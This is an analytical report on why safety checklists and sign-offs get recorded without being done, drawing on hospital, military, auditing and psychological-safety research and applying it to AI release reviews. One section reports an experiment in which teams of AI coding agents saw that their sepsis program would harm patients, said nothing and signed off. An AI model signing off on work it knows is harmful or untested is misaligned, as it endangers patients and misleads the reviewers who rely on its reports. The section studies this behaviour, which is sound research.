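Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021), in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, found a gap almost as wide as the one at the children's hospital. An audit of patients' notes at their own hospital showed 100% compliance, but observers saw 3.5%. An American hospital had a smaller gap. It had reported 97.6% compliance, but auditors who listened to audio recordings found that teams had precisely followed the checklist 73.6% of the time (Patient Safety Solutions, *What's New in the Patient Safety World*).

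The most detailed comparison is from a gynecological operating room in Copenhagen with permanent cameras and microphones. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared recordings of 45 operations, item by item, with the electronic records. Nurses had ticked 89% of the items. On the recordings, someone said 47% of them aloud at the right time.

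| Source | Recorded compliance | Observed compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | 100% of time-outs | No time-out complete; 4 of 13 items on average |
| Brown and colleagues | 100% | 3.5% |
| Patient Safety Solutions | 97.6% | 73.6% |
| Møller and colleagues | 89% of items | 47% of items |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because some count complete checklists and others count items. A team that reliably covers nine items in ten would score 90% for items but could score zero for complete checklists.

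The 47% overstates how much work the staff left undone, because they did some items silently or at another time. The Copenhagen researchers counted the pulse oximeter check as completed in only one of 45 operations, though the staff had checked the device without mentioning it. They heard the sponge and instrument count in only 15 of 36 sign-outs. Teams had counted aloud in every operation, but often too early to be sure that nothing was left inside the patient at the end.

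Other ticks are harder to excuse. Nurses recorded team introductions in 43 of the 45 operations, but the video showed them in only 3, and introductions count only if someone says them aloud. Nurses also recorded a sign-out in 42 operations, but only 36 had one, so at least six of the recorded sign-outs never happened.

The records also omitted checks that staff had done. Staff confirmed the patient's identity at every sign-in, but nurses ticked that item in only 39 cases. In 31 of the operations, nurses ticked nearly every sign-in item. In each of the other 14, they ticked items such as the patient's identity and the planned procedure but left several of the anesthesia items blank. Nurses seem to have filled in the form in blocks rather than recording each check as it happened. Surgeons led 96% of the time-outs aloud while nurses ticked the form, so the person recording a check was usually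 not the person doing it.

### What staff skip

Surgical teams mostly complete the checklist items that identify the patient and the operation, and skip those that require a conversation. Rydenfält, Johansson and colleagues (2013), in *Compliance with the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, filmed 24 operations at a Swedish county hospital. Teams most often covered the patient's identity, the procedure and antibiotics, and least often covered the site of the incision, the scans and the nurses' review. They introduced themselves in only half of the operations. In Copenhagen, surgeons stated their concerns at 31 of 45 time-outs, and anesthesia staff at 10.

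Hospitals in several countries do poorly on the sign-out, which comes when the work seems finished and people are cleaning up or leaving. *Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital* found that staff had fully completed only 64.9% of 302 paper checklists, and that more than half of the missing ticks were in the sign-out. *Improving Compliance With the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reports that staff at Prince Osman Digna Hospital in Sudan had documented introductions in just 22 of 101 operations. These incomplete records are more useful than the perfect ones at Brown's hospital because managers can see from the blanks where the problems are.

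The gap between what is recorded and what is done is not always large. In *No signs of check-list fatigue*, observers assessed 356 time-outs at three hospitals and found that teams completed about 95% of the mandatory items on average, with hospital averages ranging from 90% to 99%. Staff presumably knew they were being observed, so they may complete fewer items when they are not.

A surgical team can miss a mistake in a time-out even when every item is read aloud. Over sixteen months at a German hospital, two pediatric surgeons secretly planted errors in 120 time-outs, such as the wrong side of the body or the wrong allergy. Their colleagues caught 54% of the errors, including 77% of those about a child's sex but only 30% of those about age. Anesthesiologists made almost two-thirds of the corrections, and surgical trainees and medical students together made 7%. The surgeons corrected the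 remaining errors themselves before operating. An observer with a checklist would have marked every item as done in these time-outs, so even observed compliance is only an upper limit on how well a check works.

### A second signature

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a risky medicine. If each works out the dose from the prescription separately, both would have to make a mistake for a wrong dose to get through. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital give 5,140 doses, of which 3,563 required a double-check.

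Nurses independently double-checked 36 of those 3,563 doses, or 1%. For 92.5%, the first nurse gave the second information that could influence the answer, as when one says "that's five milliliters, right?" and the other looks and agrees. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. Where the hospital required double-checking, the researchers found no clear link between it and fewer errors. Too few checks were independent to tell whether those would have worked better.

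Nurses also double-checked about a quarter of the doses that didn't require it, and those doses had fewer errors. They may have paid more attention when they chose to check, or nurses who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful anyway.

Almost every required double-check involved two people, but the second nurse had usually heard the first one's answer, so both could make the same mistake. A release form with two signatures has the same weakness if the second person signs after reading the first one's conclusion.

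### Why honest staff sign for undone work

Few staff who fill in hospital checklists stand to gain much from a false record, and many care a great deal about their patients. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anesthesiologists about how they used the checklist. Most said that teams reviewed and documented it inconsistently, and several said staff marked it complete when it wasn't.

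A surgeon in Ontario said that nurses were "biased to mark it complete" because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. A false tick prompts no such question unless somebody was watching. The nurse who fills in the form often can't fix the underlying problem. Interviewees said that surgeons were sometimes absent at the key moments or refused to take part. In Copenhagen, gynecologists joined the sign-in for only two of the 45 operations. The nurse can then either tick the box anyway or hold up the operation and confront a surgeon who outranks her.

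Some records are false because staff have a loose idea of what "complete" means. Another surgeon told the researchers that the checklist counted as done if a team did part of it. Others were unsure who was supposed to lead it. A nurse who ticks "time-out" after a hurried exchange about the patient's name may believe the time-out took place.

Staff also skip items that seem pointless. Interviewees doubted that the checklist improved outcomes, complained that it duplicated other paperwork, and said managers had imposed it without consulting them. Four people who have worked together all morning, for example, may see little reason to introduce themselves before the fifth operation. But once staff get used to ticking items they consider silly without doing them, the ticks no longer distinguish those items from the ones that matter.

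Time pressure plays a part, even though the typical time-out in Copenhagen took only about 42 seconds for eight items. The harder part is getting everyone to stop work at the same moment, and surgeons in the Canadian interviews complained about delays in starting operations.

Targets can make this worse. Ontario published each hospital's compliance rate, but the hospitals produced the figures themselves, often by having an operating-room nurse judge whether the team had completed the checklist. The provincial rate was 92% in the spring of 2010 and never fell below 98% afterward. Staff may have adopted the checklist that quickly, but a hospital could raise its published rate just as easily by recording more checklists as complete without completing more of them.

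These interviews show how false ticks happen, but not how common each reason is. Only 22 of the 607 doctors invited and 29 of the 306 nurses took part. Those with strong feelings about the checklist were probably more likely to agree to an interview.

### Too many requirements

*Lying to Ourselves*, a 2015 study by Army War College professors Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, draws on discussions with officers across the US Army to describe how overload produces false records. It cites an earlier count in which the training required of company commanders each year took 297 days, but only 256 days were available.

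A commander in that position can't complete all the training, however hard the unit works. The Army still expected a report that each item was complete, and did not accept "we ran out of time" as an answer. Officers therefore decided which training to do properly and reported the rest as done. One officer said that when soldiers had to take an online course before deployment, each squad picked its smartest member to take it nine times so that everyone would have a certificate.

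Many officers did not think of this as lying. They called it "prioritizing", or giving headquarters what it wanted. Wong and Gerras argued that years of signing for small untruths had left officers numb to them, and that senior leaders who had once done the same now accepted reports they had reason to doubt. Their account rests on conversations, so it can't show what share of the Army's training reports were false. But if every unit reported completing all 297 days of required training in 256 days, at least some of those reports were false.

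Wong and Gerras wanted the Army to issue fewer requirements and to let commanders admit that they had not met one. Their main recommendation was not ethics courses, which would have added to the requirements. Their approach differs from the penalties and checks of the inspection game, where a person can choose between honesty and cheating. A commander with 41 more days of requirements than days available has no honest way to comply, so harsher penalties would probably lead to more careful forgeries or punish whoever first told the truth.

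### What narrowed the gap

*Remote video auditing with real-time feedback in an academic surgical suite* (Overdyk, Dowling and colleagues, 2016) reports the best experiment on monitoring checklist use. Auditors watched 23 operating rooms by camera and judged each safety pause. A team passed if it used the checklist, paid attention, took long enough and did things in the right order. At first, only randomly chosen rooms got immediate feedback, on display boards and by text message, but later all of them did.

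| Pause | Passed at the start | Passed in rooms without feedback | Passed in rooms with feedback | Passed once all rooms had feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 25% | 40% | 64% | 91% |
| Time-out | 16% | 77% | 84% | 95% |
| Sign-out | 32% | 51% | 68% | 84% |

Feedback clearly helped, most of all at the sign-in. But time-outs improved almost as much in the rooms without it, so most of that improvement must have come from something common to all the rooms. Staff may have become more aware of the cameras, or picked up better habits while working in a room with feedback. The randomization isolates the effect of feedback but does not show how much being watched helped by itself. Feedback also shortened the time between scheduled operations from about 48 minutes to 41, so the better checks did not cause delays.

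At the hospital where observers had seen 3.5% compliance, Brown and colleagues replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, coached staff, ran an education campaign and changed the procedure in response to complaints. Repeated observations showed compliance rising, but only to 63% despite these efforts. *Writing's on the wall* (Cushley, Knight and colleagues, 2021) describes another hospital that redesigned its checklist using staff feedback. By the second audit after the change, compliance had reached 99% for the sign-in and 100% for the time-out. Neither hospital had a control group, and each changed several things together, so we can't tell which changes worked.

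Patients' families can act as unpaid observers. *Adherence to the Pediatric Preinduction Checklist Is Improved When Parents Are Engaged* covers 484 sign-ins before children's operations. Staff typically completed five checks when a parent was present and two when no parent was. Parents care strongly about the answers and have no interest in getting the operation started early. However, parents may also have been absent more often when staff were in a hurry, which could explain some of the difference.

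Training whole teams together may help too. Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010) studied a program that taught surgical teams at American veterans' hospitals to hold briefings before and after operations. Annual surgical deaths fell by 18% at 74 hospitals that had received the training and by 7% at 34 that had not yet received it. The hospitals that went first were not chosen at random, and the study measured deaths, not the accuracy of records. Still, Urbach and colleagues noted that almost all the other studies that found benefits as large as Haynes and colleagues did had combined a checklist with team training or used a much longer checklist. In Ontario, nearly all hospitals offered some education about the checklist, but the province did not require team training.

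### From operating rooms to AI releases

The hospital studies mostly concern one of the four kinds of false sign-off, in which someone records a check that was not performed. The people ticking the boxes were mostly nurses describing their own team's work. The studies provide little evidence about a chief executive who misreports a review board's decision, because nobody in them fabricated a surgeon's approval.

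An AI developer that reports having completed every required evaluation is making the kind of claim that Ontario's hospitals made, and readers should want to know who watched the evaluations being done. Watching is easier for AI companies in one respect, because a tester who says she read five hundred of a model's answers has usually opened them on a computer, which can log how many she opened and for how long. The log can't show whether she thought about the answers, and it can fail together with the check, as the logging did with Anthropic's bioweapon filters.

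Finding out whether the checks prevent harm is much harder. Researchers need roughly 3,600 patients before the change and as many after it to reliably detect a fall in deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. A busy hospital can supply them within a year or so. A developer that released twenty models a year would need about 180 years for each half of the comparison, and its models and their risks would have changed greatly long before then. The most serious harms might not occur even once, whether or not anyone did the checks.

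Observing compliance does not require such numbers. A single release involves hundreds or thousands of small checks, such as reading a transcript or confirming that a filter is on, and an observer who repeats fifty of them can learn quite a lot about how the rest were done. But many decisions in an AI review have no agreed right answer. An observer can confirm that a surgical team counted the sponges, and can repeat the count, but watching reviewers judge whether a model's safeguards are strong enough shows only that they discussed the question.

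Repetition is also less of a problem for reviewers at AI labs, who don't go through the same list several times a day. Overload near a launch date seems the greater danger, although nobody alleged that OpenAI's staff signed for tests they had not run, even in the reportedly rushed testing of GPT-4o. Each new report or evaluation a company adds to its safety policy takes time before launch, and the reviewers may not control the date. If the required work takes three weeks and the schedule allows two, the company needs to move the launch, drop some requirements openly, or accept a report with blanks in it.

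## Experiments on accepting, checking and falsifying reports

Observers in operating rooms can count the checks that staff skip, but they can seldom tell what would make staff stop skipping them. The trial of video auditing gave better evidence on this because the researchers chose at random which rooms got feedback. Other experiments have tested whether nurses obey a doubtful order, whether auditors report what they measure, and whether people fill in a form more honestly if they sign it first. A recent experiment used teams of AI agents.

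### An overdose ordered by telephone

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment on 22 nurses in American hospitals. A man calling himself Dr. Smith telephoned each nurse on her ward and asked her to give a patient 20 milligrams of the drug Astroten. He said he was in a hurry and would sign the order when he arrived. The label on the box gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. No nurse knew the caller or the drug, which the researchers had made up. Hospital rules barred doctors from ordering drugs by telephone.

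Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the dose. An observer stopped each of them before she reached the patient, and the capsules were harmless. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, about half of the nurses who complied had noticed that the dose was too high but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. The others had not noticed, although the label stated the limit.

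Ritchie (2013) reports in *Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships (Hofling et al., 1966)* that Hofling's team also described the situation to 12 graduate nurses and 21 student nurses and asked what they would do. All but two said they would not give the drug. They may have meant it, but their answers were a very poor guide to what nurses did when they got the phone call. An AI company that asks its engineers whether they would question a doubtful approval should expect similarly reassuring answers.

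Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried a different version in 1977. Their caller gave the name of a real doctor at the hospital and ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well. The nurses could also talk to one another. Only 2 of 18 obeyed, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a student study guide. Both experiments were small, but chance can't explain such a large difference. The results are compatible with true obedience rates of about 1% to 35% for 2 out of 18, and 77% to almost 100% for 21 out of 22.

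It is harder to say which change made the nurses refuse, because Rank and Jacobson used a drug the nurses knew and also let them discuss the order with others. Simply Psychology emphasizes knowledge of the drug, because a nurse who knows what too much Valium does can give the doctor a reason for refusing. JoVE, which publishes teaching videos, emphasizes the chance for discussion. Nurses may also have become less deferential in the eleven years between the experiments. The doctor's familiar name can't be the explanation, since it should have made the nurses more willing to obey.

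Nurses also report obeying orders like these outside experiments. In *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, Krackow and Blass (1995) sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses, asking about the last time they had carried out or refused an order they thought might harm a patient. Those who had obeyed tended to hold the doctor more responsible than themselves. The nurses were recalling uncomfortable events, so they may have assigned the responsibility afterward.

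The telephone call in Hofling's experiment is probably the closest experimental match to a false claim of safety approval. In both, a person of higher status gives an assurance, the listener could check it but would find that awkward, and the paperwork is supposed to follow. Mira Murati had the same advantages as the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study, since she knew the review process and could ask Jason Kwon about the supposed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo.

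Hofling's experiment differs from a false claim of safety approval in two ways. Dr. Smith gave an order on his own authority, whereas an invented approval is attributed to a reviewer who can deny it. But the nurses had a written warning in their hands, while an engineer who hears that a model has passed typically sees nothing wrong with it, so she has less reason to ask questions.

### Auditors that the factory did not choose

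*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on making inspectors truthful, run with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's audit system looked strict on paper. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor every year, who was supposed to visit three times, measure the pollution in their air and water emissions, and send the readings to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report.

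But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time). A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors must have reported readings they had never taken. The regulator knew the reports were unreliable and barely looked at them. Auditors therefore faced severe penalties that almost nobody was in a position to impose, and the inspection game predicts frequent cheating under those conditions.

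The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around two large cities. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
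- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Toward the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reported readings with the colleges' readings under both systems.

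| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Repeated readings within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| False "compliant" readings | 29% | 5% |

The new system thus cut false reports of compliance by about 81%. The bottom row is the difference between the two rows above it. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in that difference, so it slightly understates how often individual readings were wrong.

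Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Under the new system, 39% of their readings still fell just below it, compared with 14% of the repeated readings, so some auditors seem to have kept making numbers up.

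The same auditing firms reported more honestly when the client could not choose or pay them and someone might repeat their measurements, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Compared with its own reports under the old system, a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new one.

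Some plants then cleaned up. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

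The way the regulator penalised plants probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over. The dirtiest plants were therefore the most likely to be penalised if reports were honest, and they made nearly all of the reductions. For AI companies, this suggests that more truthful test reports will change little unless someone who reads them is prepared to delay a release.

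The researchers could not determine which of the four changes mattered most, because they introduced all four together and had too few plants to test each one separately. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors became more accurate under the old system soon after having a reading repeated there. These comparisons offer some clues, but the researchers did not randomize either one.

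They also argue that the parts depended on one another. An auditor who faces backchecks but still depends on clients for work can profit from a reputation for leniency. If a regulator assigns auditors but pays them too little to take the measurements, they will still be tempted to invent the results. A company that adopts only the backchecks therefore can't count on a reduction close to 81%.

Copying the whole package would be difficult, because most people who review AI models work for the company that wants to release them. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the backchecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

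### Signing at the top of the form

A much easier remedy once seemed to work. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration of truthfulness before filling in a form instead of afterward. The idea was that signing first makes people think about ethics while they can still decide what to write.

In one experiment, 101 people were paid a dollar for each number puzzle they solved and reported their scores on an imitation tax form. They thought nobody could check, but the researchers could match each discarded worksheet to its owner. Among those who signed the form at the bottom, 79% overstated their scores, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. A second experiment with 60 people gave a similar result. In the third, which supposedly covered 13,488 car insurance policies, customers who signed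 at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles (10%) than those who signed at the bottom, even though higher mileage can raise premiums.

Governments in several countries tried to apply the finding. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) then reported six new experiments with 5,794 people. The position of the signature made no detectable difference in any of them. The largest laboratory experiment repeated the puzzle study with 1,235 people, about twelve times the original number. More than half of the comparison group cheated, so there was plenty of dishonesty for an effective signature to reduce.

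All five original researchers also co-wrote the new paper, but Ariella Kristal collected the data for all six new experiments, according to Many Co-Authors' *Living #24*.

While preparing the paper, the researchers noticed that the two groups' odometer readings in the old insurance data already differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began. They suspected a mistake in assigning customers to groups and published the data. Anonymous researchers downloaded it, and in 2021 they and the three behavioral scientists who write the blog Data Colada showed that it was fabricated.

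The evidence was hard to explain any other way. Real drivers' mileages cluster around typical distances, but in the file, a customer was as likely to have driven 500 miles as 20,000 or 40,000. Nobody had driven more than 50,000. Customers often round their mileage when they write it down, but the new readings contained no more round numbers than chance would produce. Half of the earlier readings for customers' first cars were in a different font, and these seemed to be copies of the other half with a small random number added.

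The data could not show who fabricated them. Ariely confirmed to BuzzFeed News that he was the only author who had dealt with the insurer, and he has denied fabricating anything. The journal retracted the paper in 2021 at the authors' request.

Two years later the bloggers alleged that a different person had tampered with the puzzle experiment. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) identified eight suspicious rows in the spreadsheet, all of which strongly supported the hypothesis. Hidden records in the Excel file suggested that someone had moved several of these rows between groups by hand. The bloggers wrote that Gino was the only author involved in collecting and analyzing the data.

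Gino denies the allegations against her, which involve at least four studies. She sued Harvard in 2023, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). She has asked him to reconsider his ruling on the breach-of-contract claim, arguing that he applied the wrong legal standard (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

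The paper's history is a better lesson in sign-offs than its experiments were. Five researchers had put their names to it. According to Data Colada, Mazar noticed in 2011 that the insurance data showed the opposite of what the team expected, and asked Ariely about it. He replied that he had mixed up the labels of the two groups while preparing the file, so she swapped them. She was right to question the anomaly, but the answer came from the person who had sent her the data. Nobody seems to have compared the file with the insurer's own records. Outsiders with no stake in the paper exposed the fabrication nine years after publication, once they could examine the file.

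Kristal and colleagues tested only where on a form people sign, and they caution that their results don't show whether honesty pledges work in general. In some other laboratory studies, people who made a pledge cheated less than people who didn't. A pledge on a release form may therefore help, but there is no reliable evidence that moving the signature line does.

### Teams of AI agents

AI companies now do much of their engineering work with AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own by writing and running code. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of agents take as much care as a single agent. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the experiments with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

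In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between missing patients and overspending. The researchers scored safety as the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught.

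The experiment compared a single agent doing the whole job with a team in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 but no more than about 5 for the two weaker models.

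Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways of organizing the team. In one, a coder could not mark a piece of work as finished until a reviewer had signed off on it. This did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not work reliably either, nor did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.

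Naming one coder as safety lead worked much better on this task. The lead had to make sure the assembled program was safe, and was allowed to change any file, whoever had written it. The researchers also had the manager write a safety document for the team before dividing up the work. They repeated the comparison with a program that recommends news articles, where safety meant leaving out misinformation.

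| Arrangement | Safety gain over the ordinary team, sepsis | Safety gain over the ordinary team, news |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 12 points |
| Group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 4 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 2 points (could be chance) |
| Safety document | 15 points | 5 points |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 9 points |

These are averages across the five models. The safety lead alone raised the sepsis score by 79 points with Mythos Preview but had no effect with Opus 4.1, and it barely helped on the news task. Combining the lead with the document worked most reliably. The combination also did best when teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

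The researchers attribute the problem largely to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to one another. They had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the assembled program, found that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. That model's instructions describe agents that "saw the harm, said nothing, signed off", much like the nurses who noticed the overdose and carried on.

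Controlling for those three behaviors shrinks the sepsis gap from 24 points to 4, but shrinks the gap on the news task only from 12 points to 10. The researchers randomly assigned the arrangements, not the behaviors, so this does not prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the sepsis gap.

A lower safety score may reflect a different choice between two stated goals rather than a mistake, since a program can catch every case of sepsis by treating everyone, at great expense. The researchers used the single agent as their standard because it had all the information and made the choice alone. They tested only Claude models, with funding from an Anthropic program, and it is unclear whether other companies' models behave the same way.

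The results are more relevant to unperformed checks than to false claims of approval. Each agent could finish its own part properly while nobody tested the whole, and no agent had to decide whether to believe a false claim of approval. If agents prepare the evidence for a release, human reviewers might receive a complete set of approved parts and wrongly assume that some agent had tested them together.

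### Strong and weak remedies

The largest improvements came from changing who did the checking, who paid for it, or who had the authority to fix a problem. Changing where people signed a form made no difference. This comparison between incentives and appeals to honesty is not entirely fair, because the Gujarat trial changed auditors' pay and working conditions, while Kristal and colleagues only moved the signature line. A stronger appeal might do better, though telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not work reliably either.

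Nobody appears to have run an experiment on sign-offs at an AI company, but a fairly small one could be informative about unperformed checks. A company could randomly choose which routine checks someone from outside the release team may repeat, tell the testers which ones, and later repeat a sample from both groups. If false records were as common as in Gujarat and fell as sharply, about 40 independent repeated checks in each group would usually be enough to detect the change. Invented approvals would be harder to study because they are probably much rarer, and because researchers would have to plant false claims among the staff, as the German surgeons did in their time-outs, and correct them before anyone released a model.

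## Surveys and field studies of speaking up

A false claim of approval lasts until someone who knows it is false contradicts it. Nobody has tested whether staff at an AI company would speak up in this situation, but researchers have spent three decades studying who raises problems at ordinary workplaces and who keeps quiet. Much of their work concerns *psychological safety*, a team's shared belief that nobody will punish its members for speaking up.

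### Seven statements about a team

Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard, published the standard questionnaire in 1999. Team members rate seven statements from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Four describe a safe team:

- Members can bring up problems and tough issues.
- Taking a risk is safe.
- Nobody would deliberately undermine a colleague's efforts.
- The team values and uses each member's skills.

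The other three describe an unsafe team:

- The team often holds mistakes against people.
- Members sometimes reject others for being different.
- Asking one another for help is difficult.

Researchers reverse the scores for the unfavorable statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average each person's scores on all seven statements. Before averaging these results across a team, they check that its members agree with one another more than with people on other teams. If half of a team scores 7 and the other half scores 1, the average of 4 doesn't reflect anyone's view, and the team has no shared belief to measure.

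### What the main studies found

The idea grew out of *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), in which Edmondson compared eight hospital units and expected the better-led ones to make fewer medication errors. They had more errors on record, and the highest rate was about ten times the lowest. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, then interviewed staff and watched them work. He found that nurses talked openly about mistakes in the units with many recorded errors and feared blame in the units with few. Edmondson concluded that the better-led units probably admitted more mistakes rather than making more.

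Edmondson studied only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors each had actually made. But if she was right, a board should not be reassured when it never hears of a disagreement among its safety reviewers.

Edmondson then surveyed 51 teams at an American office furniture company for *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). Teams with higher psychological safety more often asked for feedback and discussed their errors, and the teams that did this performed better. In addition to the teams' opinions of themselves, she collected ratings from managers who received their work.

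Status affects how safe people feel speaking up. For *Making It Safe* (2006), Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed 1,440 staff at 23 intensive care units for newborns. Doctors reported more psychological safety than nurses, and nurses reported more than respiratory therapists. Status made less difference in units where the doctors invited and valued other people's views, a behavior the researchers called leader inclusiveness. Staff who felt safer also put more effort into improving care.

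*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) pooled 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and almost 5,000 groups. After a correction for imprecise questionnaires, psychological safety had a correlation of about 0.6 with learning behavior and about 0.4 with task performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These correlations are large for workplace research. Squaring them gives the share of variation associated with psychological safety, about 36% for learning behavior and 16% for task performance, so most of the differences in performance remain unexplained.

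### Why people stay silent

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. Thirty-four (85%) remembered at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important problem with a boss. Twelve feared being seen as complainers or troublemakers, eleven feared damaging a relationship, and nine feared retaliation. Ten thought speaking up would make no difference.

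Almost three-quarters of those who had stayed silent said that colleagues also knew about the problem and felt just as unable to mention it. This weakens the hope that somebody will speak up if enough people know. If five colleagues each had a 30% chance of speaking up and decided independently, there would be an 83% chance that at least one did. When all five fear the same boss, that chance could be much closer to 30%.

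Some of this caution has little to do with how a particular boss behaves. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), Detert and Edmondson used interviews at a large technology company and several surveys to identify beliefs that people carry from job to job:

- A boss will take criticism of a project personally.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over a boss's head.
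- Nobody should embarrass a boss in public.
- Speaking up harms careers.

People who held these beliefs more strongly stayed silent more often, even after the researchers allowed for differences in how their leaders acted.

If an employee hears a chief executive misstate an approval, correcting it in the meeting would break the rule against embarrassing a boss in public, and writing to the board would break the rule against going over a boss's head. Asking the reviewer privately breaks neither rule. Mira Murati did this when she asked Jason Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and a company could make it easier by telling all staff whom to ask. The belief that speaking up requires solid data is harder to overcome, because someone who merely suspects that an approval is missing will wait for proof that only the reviewers can give.

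### How good the evidence is

Most of these studies compare questionnaire answers with other questionnaire answers. If the same employee rates both how safe she feels speaking up in her team and how often the team discusses errors, a good mood can raise both ratings. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a team that performs well has fewer failures to blame people for and may feel safer as a result. People's accounts of their own courage are also unreliable, as Hofling's experiment with nurses showed.

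Randomized trials avoid these problems, but few exist, and one of the better ones was disappointing. Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016) recruited 71 practicing anesthesiologists for *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*. They gave a randomly chosen group a workshop on speaking up, then put everyone through a simulated operation with planned occasions to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anesthesiologist. The researchers did not detect more speaking up among the doctors who had taken the workshop. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and one workshop may be too little to change a habit. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) reviewed attempts to increase speaking up in health care and found mixed results.

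Very high psychological safety may do harm. In *The Limits of Psychological Safety*, Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023) found that performance on routine tasks improved with psychological safety up to a point and then declined, though less so where teams held their members accountable. In *Thick as Thieves*, a study of 126 student teams, Pearsall and Ellis (2011) found that teams inclined to judge actions by their results cheated more if their members felt safe with one another. A tester who ticks a box for answers she hasn't read is doing routine work badly, and colleagues who feel very comfortable together might let it pass. So even a candid team needs an outsider to repeat some of the checks.

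### Contradicting a chief executive

All seven of Edmondson's statements are about colleagues on the same team. A safety tester could give her team the top score on every one without knowing what would happen if she told a launch meeting that the chief executive was wrong. The studies of hospital units are closer to that situation because they include differences in status, but a nurse and the doctor she corrects still look after the same patient and will work together the next day.

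In *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (2010), Detert and Treviño found that people at a technology company judged the risk of speaking up partly by leaders two or more levels above them, including some they seldom met. Employees can therefore be candid with their own manager and still say nothing to the top of the company.

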